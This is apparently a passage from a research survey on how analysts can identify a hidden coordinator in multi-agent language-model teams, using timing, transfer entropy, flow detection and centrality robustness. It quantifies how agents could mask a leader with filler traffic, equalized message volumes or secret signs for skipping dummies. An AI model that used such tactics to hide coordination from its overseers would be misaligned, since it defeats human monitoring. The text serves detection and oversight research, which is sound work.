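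A language model can also trace which earlier statements each statement drew on. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) have a model do this by working backwards from the final answer. They then compute Shapley values from those dependencies without rerunning anything. In a three-agent medical team, this took 86% fewer model calls than testing every combination, and the two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81. The method depends on the model recognizing where an idea came from, and a recipient may repeat an instruction's wording without having needed the instruction.

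Asking a model to imagine the team without an agent works less well. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), the models acting as judges generally overestimated how well the remaining agents would do, and so underestimated the missing agent's importance. Using stronger judges didn't eliminate this error. The study also found that the type of intervention affects how concentrated influence appears. In centralized teams, the evenness of the agents' importance (1 if all matter equally) was 0.58 when the researchers deleted agents, but 0.93 when they swapped the agents' underlying models. A Gini coefficient of influence therefore means little unless the analyst also reports which intervention was used.

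Tracing is most useful for deciding what to rerun. If it narrows the search to five possible leaders, silencing each in turn takes 1,200 runs at 200 runs per version, while testing every link takes 18,200.

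## Weighting links by timing

An analyst who can't read the messages or rerun the agents can still use the timestamps. If a worker is usually quiet but nearly always writes within seconds of hearing from the coordinator, its messages probably depend on the coordinator's. Timing measures turn such patterns into link weights. They give almost no weight to links that carry only randomly timed filler, but they can rank filler at the top when it comes from automated accounts that post in step with each other, because they weight those accounts heavily.

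### Chains that respect the order of time

A graph that merges all the messages from a run contains paths that no information could have taken. If B writes to C at 10:00 and A writes to B at 10:05, the graph has a path from A through B to C, but nothing in A's message could have reached C that way. In a time-respecting path, each agent receives a message before it sends the next one. Counting only these paths would keep relays that never happened from raising B's betweenness.

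Timing can rule out influence but can't establish it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) separates an exposure graph, which records whose messages an agent has seen so far, from an influence graph, whose links are a subset of the exposure links. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, likewise treats a dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for one side to have influenced the other.

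Filler makes message order less useful. Suppose A sends B $m$ messages at random times, and B sends C the same number. A time-respecting path from A to C is missing only if all of B's messages come before all of A's, which has probability one half for $m=1$, one sixth for $m=2$ and about 1 in 185,000 for $m=10$. In a busy log, nearly every path therefore respects time order. Limiting the delay between receiving and sending helps. If the ten messages on each link are spread over ten hours and B must write to C within a minute of hearing from A, a path appears by chance only about 15% of the time.

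### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how regularly one agent's activity follows another's. Divide the log into short time steps. Let $X_t$ be 1 if agent A sends a message in step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and define $Y_t$ in the same way for agent B. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits: it is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The transfer entropy from A to B is

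$$T_{X\to Y}=H(Y_t\mid Y_{\text{past}})-H(Y_t\mid Y_{\text{past}},X_{\text{past}}).$$

Transfer entropy from A to B is how much knowing A's past reduces uncertainty about B's next step when B's own past is already known.

Suppose A flips a fair coin at every step and sends a message on heads, and B copies A one step later. B's own past doesn't help predict its next step, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing A's last step removes that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0, because B only repeats flips that A has already made.

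Suppose A sends a message at every step. Its timing series is constant and can't help predict anything, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0, even if A's messages contain orders that B obeys.

Between these two cases, filler weakens the signal gradually. Let B copy A's coin flips but also send filler in some of the steps in which it would otherwise be silent:

| Share of B's silent steps filled | Transfer entropy from A to B, in bits |
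|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

The values are the same if A sends the filler and B responds only to the real messages. If both agents fill half of their silent steps, 0.07 bits remain. Two agents that exchange only randomly timed filler have a transfer entropy of 0, however much they send. Randomly timed filler therefore reduces the weight of real links without adding weight to decoy links.

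Weighting links by transfer entropy can identify the coordinator when every pair of agents exchanges the same number of messages. If the workers answer the coordinator promptly and send one another filler at random times, only the coordinator's links have a transfer entropy above 0. The analyst needs a log long enough to distinguish small transfer entropies from zero.

### Spam at the top of the list

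In *Information Transfer in Social Media*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011) tested transfer entropy on three weeks of Twitter data from 2010, with about 3.5 million tweets containing web links from 800,000 users. They kept users who had posted at least ten links and computed the transfer entropy between users and their followers, using only the times of the tweets. The calculation predicted whether a user would post in a given second from whether each user in the pair had posted in the previous ten minutes, the two hours before that and the day before that.

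As a check, the researchers counted how often a follower posted a web address after the user had. This count had a correlation of 0.22 with transfer entropy, which explains only about 5% of the variation but is notable for a measure based on timing alone. The count also misses influence that leaves no copied address. Users with the same number of followers could differ tenfold in total outgoing transfer entropy. The rapper Soulja Boy and the Brazilian presidential candidate Marina Silva had almost the same total, although he had six times as many followers, because her posts better predicted the behaviour of individual followers.

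The links with the highest transfer entropy all joined promotional accounts. The two accounts at the top posted identical messages within seconds of each other, and Twitter later banned many of the others. Among the 1,000 strongest links, the largest connected group was 600 users in Brazil, most of whom had advertised a service for gaining followers. Ver Steeg and Galstyan were not surprised, since automated systems are very predictable. Timing weights can therefore promote filler when an analyst is looking for a leader, because a script that makes one account repeat another produces a stronger signal than a coordinator whose workers think before they answer.

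### Adding what agents say

Ver Steeg and Galstyan later applied the same idea to the content of messages in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012). Content transfer, their measure, captures how much Y's latest tweet helps predict the topic of X's next one, beyond what X's previous tweet reveals. They used a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of subjects, to turn tweets into lists of up to 200 numbers. Then they compared all pairs among 770 users who had posted at least 100 tweets in a month.

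The top-ranked pair again involved copying. One account had a content transfer of 0.24 to the other and only 0.01 in the opposite direction. In 228 of their 288 exchanges, both had posted the same news story, with the same account always first. They didn't follow or mention each other, so a graph of visible contacts would not have linked them. But they may both have taken stories from one news source that reached the first account sooner.

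Content transfer did better with accounts that repeat themselves. One user posted the same appeal many times and then switched to an advertisement, at about the same time that another user switched from one repeated headline to the next. A simpler measure that ignored the second user's past found a strong connection. Content transfer was low because the second user's previous tweet was enough to predict the next. Accounting for the recipient's past therefore removes some repetitive filler that a plain correlation would count as a connection.

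To look for ordinary social influence, the researchers picked 38 users who often mentioned one another. A pair in which one user had mentioned the other ranked above a pair without a mention 64.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scores. This was the best result from several topic models, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. Of the 100 highest-scoring pairs, 20 had a mention, about twice the rate expected by chance.

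Language models have since made topic models unnecessary for this purpose. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano's *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to predict each word of a reply twice, once with the other speaker's messages visible and once with them hidden. The average gain in log-probability from including those messages is the semantic transfer entropy. The analyst doesn't need access to the agent that wrote the reply, because any suitable model can make the predictions.

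In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the measure averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. It was higher from persuader to persuadee in 98% of the conversations. Part of this difference may only reflect who asks the questions, since a question makes its answer easier to predict. The measure was lower when persuaders told personal stories or stressed their credibility, but Goodall and colleagues do not conclude that these tactics failed. In recordings of therapy sessions, the measure from therapist to client was higher in the poor sessions (1.62) than in the good ones (0.76). A high value shows that one speaker steers the other's words, so a coordinator that lets its workers decide for themselves might score low.

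Their formula holds the messages of all other speakers fixed, so it gives little weight to an order that two agents send, as does removing one link at a time. Goodall and colleagues also split the information from several sources into parts that are unique to one source, shared between sources or available only from a combination. Two sources give 4 such parts, three give 18 and four give 166, so a full breakdown for nine workers is infeasible.

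### Finding a relay among dummy packets

Network engineers have studied a stricter version of the timing problem, in which an observer sees only when two computers send encrypted packets. The observer wants to know whether the second computer is forwarding packets from the first, although both also send dummy packets. He and Tong (2008), in *Detection of information flows*, assume that the second computer either must forward each real packet within a limited delay or can store only a limited number of them, and either limit leaves a pattern in the packet timing.

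With a maximum delay of $\Delta$, the detector goes through the first computer's packets in order. It pairs each one with the earliest unused packet that the second computer sends within the next $\Delta$ seconds. No other way of pairing finds more matches. If the two streams are independent, with packets arriving at random at an average rate of $\lambda$, the share of packets that match by chance is

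$$\frac{\lambda\Delta}{1+\lambda\Delta}.$$

A real flow produces more matches than this as long as dummies make up less than the remaining share, $1/(1+\lambda\Delta)$. He and Tong proved that below this limit, a detector's false-alarm and miss rates both go to zero as the log grows. If the share of dummies exceeds the limit, a flow can look exactly like independent traffic, so a longer log doesn't help detect it.

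Suppose two agents each send three messages a minute, and a relay takes at most 10 seconds. Then $\lambda\Delta=0.5$, a third of the messages match by chance, and the detector can tolerate a dummy share of up to two thirds. It can find a real flow of just over one message a minute. If the agents each send six messages a minute, the tolerable dummy share drops to one half, so the real flow must exceed three a minute. Extra traffic makes detection harder because it reduces the share of real messages and creates more accidental matches.

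Long chains are easier to detect because a dummy packet is much less likely to fit the timing by chance at several relays in a row than at one. He and Tong (2007), in *Detecting information flows*, showed that the share of dummies a detector can tolerate approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of relays on the route grows. By contrast, effects on the final result almost vanished in the longest chains that Chen and colleagues replayed.

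The formula for chance matches assumes random timing, but scheduled agents don't send at random. *The Embedding Capacity of Information Flows Under Renewal Traffic* (Marano, Matta and colleagues, 2011) extended the formula to other timing patterns and found that more regular streams match more often by chance. When $\lambda\Delta$ is large, the unmatched share is roughly $\gamma/(\lambda\Delta)$, where $\gamma$ is the variance of the intervals between packets divided by the square of their mean. Random timing has $\gamma=1$. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats intervals with a standard deviation below half the mean, or $\gamma$ below 0.25, as a sign of automatic scheduling. Two unrelated accounts on such schedules would leave at most about a quarter as many messages unmatched as the random model predicts, so an analyst using that model could mistake them for a relay.

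The theory also assumes that each real packet leads to exactly one forwarded packet. This holds for an agent that passes messages along but not for a coordinator that waits for nine reports and then writes one instruction, so the method is better at finding brokers than leaders.

### Turns, timestamps and the length of the log

Many teams of language-model agents take fixed turns. If each agent writes once per round, its own past predicts its timing perfectly, so the transfer entropy between every pair of agents is 0. The exact times within a turn mostly show how long each model took to write. In such teams, the analyst has to measure what changes from turn to turn.

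In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) weight links by timing to detect attacks that spread from agent to agent. For each turn, they convert an agent's messages, use of shared memory, tool calls and runtime behaviour into lists of numbers. They predict the recipient's behaviour from its own history, then measure how strongly the part this doesn't predict depends on the sender. They tested the system on 2,908 runs from four agent frameworks.

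When links were weighted by plain similarity between sender and recipient, a run under attack scored higher than a normal run 74.8% of the time. This rose to 79.7% with a measure of dependence that ignored the recipient's history, and to 90.8% with conditional transfer entropy, which accounts for that history. The full system reached 90.6%, but only 80.6% using messages alone, so a message log lacks much of the evidence. The system identified the agent where an attack began in 73% to 86% of detected cases, depending on the framework and test set. Agents that passed the attack on were harder to identify because they resemble hubs that handle a lot of traffic.

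Venkatesh and colleagues average all the messages that one agent sends another within a turn, so sending the same message ten times adds no weight. But if an agent sent nine greetings along with an order, the greetings would make up most of the average, so filler could still dilute the signal. The researchers did not test the system against attackers who adapt to it.

When agents don't take fixed turns and reply almost instantly, the short delays make accidental matches less likely, but the timestamps must be precise enough to show who wrote first. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's shortest window into the past was ten minutes, which suited people, but a team of agents may finish a whole exchange in that time. If rounded timestamps force the analyst to allow a minute for a relay instead of 10 seconds, the tolerable share of dummies in the example with three messages a minute falls from 67% to 25%.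 Agaskar, He and Tong (2010) likewise found in *Distributed Detection of Multi-Hop Information Flows With Fusion Capacity Constraints* that the tolerable share depends on how much observers compress the timestamps they report.

Missing messages do even more harm. When Ver Steeg and Galstyan deleted random events from simulated data, the measured transfer entropy dropped so sharply that they could no longer recover the direction of influence. A log that investigators have to piece together, as METR did for part of the message board's traffic, may have both gaps and wrong times.

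Even a perfect log may be too short to estimate transfer entropy accurately. The last $k$ steps can form $2^k$ patterns for one agent and $4^k$ for two agents together. Suppose two unconnected agents each send a message in a random half of all steps. If the analyst uses three steps of history for each and has 100 steps of data, the estimated transfer entropy will average about 0.4 bits, although the true value is 0. With 10,000 steps, the average error falls to about 0.004 bits. The clean ten-agent example has only ten messages on each link, which is enough for only a very crude estimate.

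Pooling agents' activity gives the analyst more data. In *Who is driving the conversation?*, Castro-Gonzalez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) combined the Twitter activity of 581 British members of parliament and, separately, that of 8,606 journalists. The journalists' activity helped predict the politicians' activity on Brexit and COVID-19, but the results for two other topics were unclear. An analyst could similarly test whether a suspected coordinator's messages predict the workers' combined activity, though this wouldn't show which workers follow the coordinator.

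### Drift and shared triggers

A standard safeguard against chance results is to shuffle one agent's time series many times and accept a link only if the real transfer entropy is higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this fails when agents change over time. They paired learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. Each agent explored at random at first and then gradually settled down. The test falsely linked 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, because shuffling destroyed the trend the two agents shared.

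Shuffling only within short blocks of time keeps the trend. This lowered the false alarm rate to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%, but the rate remained at 9.8% in a version with four learners. When the researchers added artificial links of a known strength to the first game, the block method detected 82.5% of them. The method can miss influence that builds up slowly, because such influence looks like part of the trend.

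The agents in Papadopoulos and Psannis's games were small learning programs, but the activity of language model teams also drifts over time. Agents often greet each other first, then work, then report, so their activity rises and falls together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) compared its measures with shuffled and time-shifted data, and as an extra check removed the average trend and shuffled in blocks. Removing the trend matters because, in Papadopoulos and Psannis's games, time-shifting a series without removing its trend still gave false alarms in 98% to 100% of pairs.

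A shared trigger is harder to deal with. Suppose a scheduler flips the coin and, on heads, wakes A at once and B one step later. The log is identical to the one in which B copies A, and the transfer entropy is again 1 bit. Ver Steeg and Galstyan saw something similar on Twitter, where Marina Silva's activity and that of a Brazilian news service predicted each other, although neither account mentioned the other, probably because both were following the election campaign.

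Timing can suggest a false link between two workers when both are responding to the coordinator. If worker B answers the coordinator's messages after one step and worker C after two, B seems to lead C. Controlling for the coordinator's past messages removes this false link, but controlling for B's also removes the real link from the coordinator to C, because B's messages contain the same information. If B sometimes fails to answer, the coordinator's messages predict C's better than B's do, and the analyst can tell which link is real. If B always answers, the analyst can't distinguish the two links from the log and has to rerun the system with B's messages blocked to see whether C still responds.

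## What filler costs the agents that send and read it

Agents can't send unlimited filler, because every message takes tokens to write and usually more tokens to read. If each of $n$ agents sends one filler message to every other agent, the log grows by $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. For the roughly 1,200 agents that METR investigated, it would be about 1.4 million, more than 20 times the 63,000 messages found on their board.

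Hiding a coordinator completely takes even more filler. In the ten-agent example, equalizing volume across all pairs, which defeats every volume measure, takes 720 filler messages on top of 180 real ones. A star of $n$ agents needs $(n-2)/2$ filler messages for each real one, so the ratio rises from 4 in a group of ten to 49 in a group of a hundred. Smaller distortions take much less filler. One worker needs only 81 filler messages to rank first on messages sent, and 72 greetings reduce the coordinator's unweighted betweenness to 0. The amount of filler required therefore protects an analyst mainly against complete equalization, and mainly in large groups.

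### Writing and reading

If every message is 100 tokens long, the workers in the symmetric case write 72,000 tokens of filler, while the whole group writes 18,000 tokens of real messages. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), reading a message takes about as much computation as writing it. Writing and reading a message therefore takes about twice as much computation as writing alone if one agent reads it, and about ten times as much if it is broadcast to nine agents.

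Agents also tend to read the same message many times. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software usually puts earlier messages back into the prompt at every turn. *Agent Capsules* (2026) lists this repetition among the main costs of running a group. Suppose each of nine workers takes ten turns, receives one 100-token filler message from each of the others before every turn, and rereads all the earlier ones. Each worker reads 8 filler messages on the first turn and 80 on the last, or 440 in total. Together, the workers read 396,000 tokens of filler, 5.5 times as many as they wrote. Doubling the number of turns would double the writing but nearly quadruple the reading.

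Reading can cost more in total than writing, even though providers usually charge less per token read than per token written, and caching can make rereading cheaper still. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran teams of five GPT-4 agents on general-knowledge questions. With one agent framework, the agents read 486,034 tokens and wrote 89,224, for $7.54. These figures fit prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so reading made up nearly two thirds of the cost.

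Single agents read about as much as they write. In *AgentDropout*'s tests (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a lone agent read an average of 68,000 tokens per benchmark and wrote 67,000, while a team that discussed the problems over several rounds read 4.7 million and wrote 1.0 million. Adding links between agents also increases reading more than writing. In one of *MOC*'s experiments on coding problems, raising the link density from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the tokens read by 12% and the tokens written by 5%.

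### What dummy traffic costs in anonymous networks

Researchers who study anonymous communication have proved how much dummy traffic (the network equivalent of filler) it takes to hide senders from an observer. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe, 2020) compares the main results.

The strictest goal is to hide everything about the senders, including how much each one sends. If an observer knows that the network delivered 180 real messages, anyone who sent fewer than 180 messages can't have sent them all. For every sender to remain a possible source of all 180, each must send at least 180 messages, counting both real and dummy ones. With $h$ honest senders, this takes at least $h-1$ dummies per real message.

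In the ten-agent example, that would be 1,620 dummies, more than twice the 720 that equalize the volumes. With 720, the analyst can't tell which agent is the coordinator but still knows that no agent sent more than 90 real messages.

Hiding who sent one particular message is cheaper, but it involves a trade-off. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymity Trilemma*, proved that a network can't combine strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic. Suppose an observer knows that one of two people sent a message, and that it must have left within a window of $\ell$ rounds. If one of them sent nothing in that window, the other is the sender. When each person sends something, real or dummy, with probability $p$ per round, the observer can rule out the innocent suspect with probability

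$$(1-p)^{\ell}.$$

At $p=0.1$ and $\ell=10$, this is 35%. Doubling the traffic lowers it to 11%. Doubling the window lowers it to 12% but lengthens delays. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) later showed that users who coordinate can do better than this result predicted, though they still face a trade-off. Agents on a team could easily coordinate.

*On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks* (2019) considers an observer who can also block messages. The observer blocks everything a suspect sends and checks whether an expected message still arrives. An analyst who silences an agent and reruns the team is running much the same test. The observer's test can fail if copies of the message arrive by other routes, and the analyst's can fail if the same instruction also comes from a second source.

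These results apply only partly to agent logs. An analyst with a message log already knows who sent each message and needs to work out which messages were real. The bounds also give the minimum overhead needed to hide from an observer who can't tell dummy messages from real ones. A group could accept that overhead and still be exposed if the analyst can read the text. The counting argument applies best to agent logs because it needs only totals. It works, for example, when an analyst sees encrypted messages but knows roughly how many the task required.

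The bounds may also be stricter than a group needs in practice. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the bounds require every user to remain a possible sender, although fewer would often be enough. They conclude that almost no existing system meets the strictest bound.

Dummy traffic adds less overhead when there is plenty of real traffic. Feghhi and Leith (2016), in *An Efficient Web Traffic Defence Against Timing-Analysis Attacks*, note that sending web traffic at a constant rate can add more than 100% to the bandwidth. Their system pools several page visits and adds dummies only when it has too little real data to send. Its overhead was typically below 20% on lightly used connections and fell to zero as traffic grew. Similarly, if every pair of workers in the ten-agent example already exchanged 5 real messages each way, equalizing the volumes would take 360 filler messages instead of 720.

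### How much traffic ordinary teams can do without

Cooperating agents also send many messages that they don't need. Zhang and colleagues proposed a formal definition of this redundancy. A communication graph $\mathcal G$ is redundant if a graph $\mathcal G_{\text{sub}}$ with the same agents and fewer links does the task at least as well:

$$\phi(\mathcal G_{\text{sub}})\ge\phi(\mathcal G),$$

where $\phi$ measures the quality of the team's answers. The links missing from the smaller graph are the redundant ones. A redundant link doesn't always carry filler, though, because it may repeat an instruction that another link also carries.

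Randomly removing 10% to 30% of the links in teams of four GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions by up to 2.83%. The researchers who ran this test also developed AgentPrune, a method that gives each link an adjustable weight, trains the weights on a small number of questions, and permanently deletes the links with the lowest weights. On general-knowledge and coding problems, AgentPrune cut the tokens read by 28% to 73%, while accuracy changed by little more than a point. The savings came mostly from reading. In one case, the pruned team read 36% fewer tokens but wrote 7% more.

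Wang and colleagues' AgentDropout also removes agents and can choose different ones for each round of discussion. Compared with AgentPrune, it reduced tokens read by 21.6% and tokens written by 18.4%, and raised accuracy by 1.14 points. At a dropout rate of 80%, a team running on a small Llama 3 model read 856,000 tokens instead of 4.7 million and scored 66.0%, compared with 65.7% for the full team.

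Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*, include the cost of messages in the goal itself. They look for the graph that minimizes

$$-U+\lambda C,$$

where $U$ is the team's score, $C$ is the number of tokens transmitted, and $\lambda$ sets how much the tokens matter. Their program chooses the agents and the link weights separately for each task. It averaged 91.04% on six benchmarks and cut the tokens read by between 22% and 90% compared with earlier methods. When the researchers let it adjust links but not remove agents, prompts became 22% to 30% longer and accuracy fell by 2 to 3.5 points.

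One of the researchers' examples suggests that analysts can misjudge by eye which messages a task needed. For a question about society and economics, the program kept agents in the roles of doctor and programmer, and that team did better than any they assembled by hand.

Later methods have cut token use further. *GoAgent* (2026) used 17% fewer tokens than the best earlier method it was compared with, and *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) lists other methods with reductions of up to 94.5%.

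These savings depend heavily on the tasks. A single agent can answer most of the test questions, so a team has little need to exchange messages. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a lone Llama 3 agent scored 64.2%, only 1.6 points below the full team. Teams in which each agent holds part of the data, as in *Silo-Bench*, would probably lose much more from such cuts.

A large amount of removable traffic is normal and doesn't show that anyone meant to hide a leader. Equal message volumes between agents don't prove intent either. In one common form of debate, every agent receives all the others' answers at the start of each round, so every pair exchanges the same number of messages by design.

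### The receiver's dilemma

An agent that receives filler can treat it like any other message, which uses tokens and may spoil its work. It can instead recognize the filler and skip it, but only if something distinguishes filler from real messages, and an analyst may be able to find that difference too.

Irrelevant text can greatly reduce a model's performance. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such text to problems from 11 datasets. A random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 62.5, and text that resembled the problem without helping to solve it lowered the score to 48.0. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The random chat lowered the model's score by only about 4 points on competition maths, but from 74.8 to 40.0 on customer-service tasks for a retailer. Giving models tools improved their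 results on the original problems but worsened them on those with added text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and models can be trained to handle irrelevant text better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's scores by 30% to 40%, but by 10% after training on examples with irrelevant context.

The harm depends on how closely the filler resembles real messages. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a numeric code among up to 100 distracting sentences. It was always right when the distractors had a different label, such as "backup code", and almost always wrong when they differed from the real sentence only in the number. Among 50 distractors, one near-copy reduced accuracy to 67% and two reduced it to 33%, though each figure comes from only 15 trials.

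Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, explain why a few look-alikes matter so much. They mixed obvious filler, such as endless repetitions of "The grass is green", with passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. If $p$ is the share of look-alikes in the mix, the share of the model's attention that goes to the right passage is

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the distractors would compete for attention if they were all obvious filler, $b$ is how strongly they would compete if they were all look-alikes, and $c$ covers the rest of the prompt. Because $b$ is much larger than $a$, even a small $p$ makes the fraction drop sharply. In one test, the first 10% of look-alikes caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

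Agents may also act on convincing filler. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that an incorrect message from another agent changed the answer in up to 32% of cases where an agent would have been correct by itself. In 94% of the audited harmful cases, the agent had copied the wrong answer from the message. A group that filled its log with realistic but false instructions would risk having its own workers follow them.

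Filler that does little harm is therefore likely to differ visibly from real messages. It may use a stock phrase, carry a label or not mention the task, and a content filter can detect any of these. If the filter misses the difference, the analyst can still find ignored filler by rerunning the recipients without it.

Agents that share a secret sign could know which messages to skip, even when a content filter or an analyst reading the text could not. Anonymous networks depend on this kind of sign. An encrypted dummy looks like any other packet to an outsider, but a relay or the receiver recognizes it and discards it. If software discarded the filler before the model saw it, the recipients would avoid the distraction and most of the work of reading it, although the senders would still have to write it.

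The analyst then needs evidence from outside the messages. A recipient's recorded prompts show which messages reached the model, and the software's code may show how it chose them. The agents must also have received or agreed on the secret somewhere, possibly earlier in the log. Public signatures, like those some agents used on the board that METR studied, don't cause this problem because anyone can check them.

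### Message budgets and rate limits

A fixed token budget makes filler compete with the agents' work. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for each agent's turn:

$$B_{\text{eff}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{B-\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_k}{K\,T}\right).$$

$B$ is the group's total budget, $K$ the number of agents and $T$ the number of rounds. $C_k$ is what agent $k$ spends on overhead such as instructions and message histories.

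Suppose the ten-agent group has 600,000 tokens for ten rounds. Each message is 100 tokens long, and the only overhead is rereading the messages received. Without filler, reading takes 99,000 tokens and leaves each agent 5,010 per turn. In the symmetric case, reading takes 495,000 and leaves each agent 1,050 per turn, of which 900 go to writing its nine messages and 150 remain for work. If the agents know about the budget, filler on this scale is better evidence of intent than the same filler in a group without a limit.

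Rate limits can prevent some distortions while allowing others. In the ten-agent example, a cap of 90 messages per agent would let the coordinator send all its real messages and stop any worker from overtaking it on messages sent. But every worker could still send 90, enough to produce the symmetric case. A cap of 270 messages for the whole group would allow only 90 filler messages, far too few to equalize the volumes, but one worker could still use 81 of them to overtake the coordinator. With both caps, a worker could at most tie with the coordinator.

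Limits also change how agents write. On the board that METR studied, a limit on the length of entries led agents to post more of them. A cap on the number of messages would instead encourage fewer, longer ones. A token budget depends less on how agents divide their text, but it can also keep them from sending useful messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that compact one-time messages can work as well as an exchange of questions and replies, but that agents may have to do more computation to deliver fewer tokens.

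## Testing measures against noise and against adversaries

Most of the thresholds given so far come from formulas or from one small made-up group. Before relying on a measure, an analyst should try it on networks whose most central members are already known. Network scientists have often run such tests with links added at random, but seldom against an adversary trying to make the measures fail.

### Links added at random

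Platig, Ott and Girvan (2018), in *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, built networks of 2,500 nodes and compared each node's score before and after introducing errors in the links. They used random graphs, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, and scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest. Both error models delete some true links at random and add false ones. The first adds false links between random pairs of unlinked nodes, while the second gives more of them to nodes that already have many links.

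In random graphs, the first model weakened all three measures they tested: degree, betweenness and a score based on how much a node's removal changes the network as a whole. If no true links are missing and there are $\alpha$ false links for every true one, their formulas imply that the correlation between true and measured degree is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha}},$$

or 0.71 when half of all links are false. Scale-free networks kept much higher correlations, because a few extra links make little difference to a hub. Under the second model, adding false links could even raise the correlation after deletions had lowered it, because the new links followed the original ranking. Filler that agents send in proportion to their real traffic is similarly harmless.

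Scale-free networks lost most of their advantage when Platig and colleagues instead checked how many of the top 10% of nodes stayed there. A few huge hubs can keep the correlation high while the nodes just below them change places. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the nodes, can also stay high when the top nodes change. In one test in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), changing an assumption about how easily agents are swayed replaced three of the top ten nodes, although the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.989.

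Real networks differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. In *Understanding Stability of Noisy Networks through Centrality Measures and Local Connections* (2016), Ufimtsev, Mukherjee and colleagues added links at random to 11 networks of 62 to 9,877 nodes. They compared the top nodes before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes on both lists divided by the number on either. Adding an average of 2.5 links per node was enough to change the results significantly. Degree was the most stable measure, and its overlap was mostly 0.7 or more in nine of the networks. Betweenness and closeness failed in more networks than degree did.

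The researchers give two reasons why some rankings change little under noise. Top nodes often fall into clusters with similar scores, and noise reorders nodes within a cluster but rarely moves them between clusters. A top-five list is therefore unreliable if the fifth and sixth nodes have nearly the same score. Rankings by betweenness and closeness also tended to be more stable when the top nodes had many links to one another. In the ten-agent example, the coordinator has nine contacts and each worker has one, so 2.5 extra contacts per worker would normally leave the coordinator first by degree.

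Shen and Kolaczyk (2026), in *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks*, compared degree with eigenvector centrality. The eigenvector score $x_i$ of node $i$ is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\sum_j a_{ij}x_j,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. Unlike PageRank, this score has no random jumps, and nodes with many links don't split their influence among them. The researchers generated 50 scale-free networks of 1,000 nodes, added and removed links at random 50 times in each, and checked how much of the top ten survived. The two measures did about equally well at low noise. As noise increased, degree became consistently more reliable.

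A false link changes the degree of only the two nodes it joins. It also changes their eigenvector scores, and through them the scores of their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. Recovering the top $k$ nodes by degree depends mainly on whether the gap between the last node on the list and the next one is large compared with the random variation. Suppose each unlinked pair in a network of 1,000 nodes has a 1% chance of being recorded as linked, and the nodes near the cutoff have about 50 links. Each of these nodes gains about 9 false links, give or take 3. By Shen and Kolaczyk's leading-order condition, reliably recovering the top ten then requires a gap of roughly 11 or 12 links. Losing each true link with the same 1% probability would cause a variation of only 0.7 links, because these nodes have far fewer true links than absent ones. False links, the kind of error that filler creates,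 are therefore usually the bigger problem in sparse networks.

These results apply only partly to filler. All three link-error studies ignore link weights and direction, and they mostly place false links independently of one another, but a spammer's links all start at the same agent. Filler can also create many more false links than the studies allowed for. Platig and colleagues stopped at one false link per true link, whereas uniform chatter in the ten-agent example creates four per true link.

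### The analyst's choice against a hidden leader

People can alter a network so that its leader ranks lower in centrality. *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures* (Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues, 2021) studies which measure an analyst should use when expecting such changes. It models the problem as a game. The analyst moves first, choosing degree, closeness, betweenness or eigenvector centrality, or setting a probability of using each. The leader then responds, knowing those probabilities.

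The analyst's best choice depended on the type of network:

| Network | Probability of using degree | Probability of using eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Small-world (mostly local links, with a few shortcuts) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.62 |

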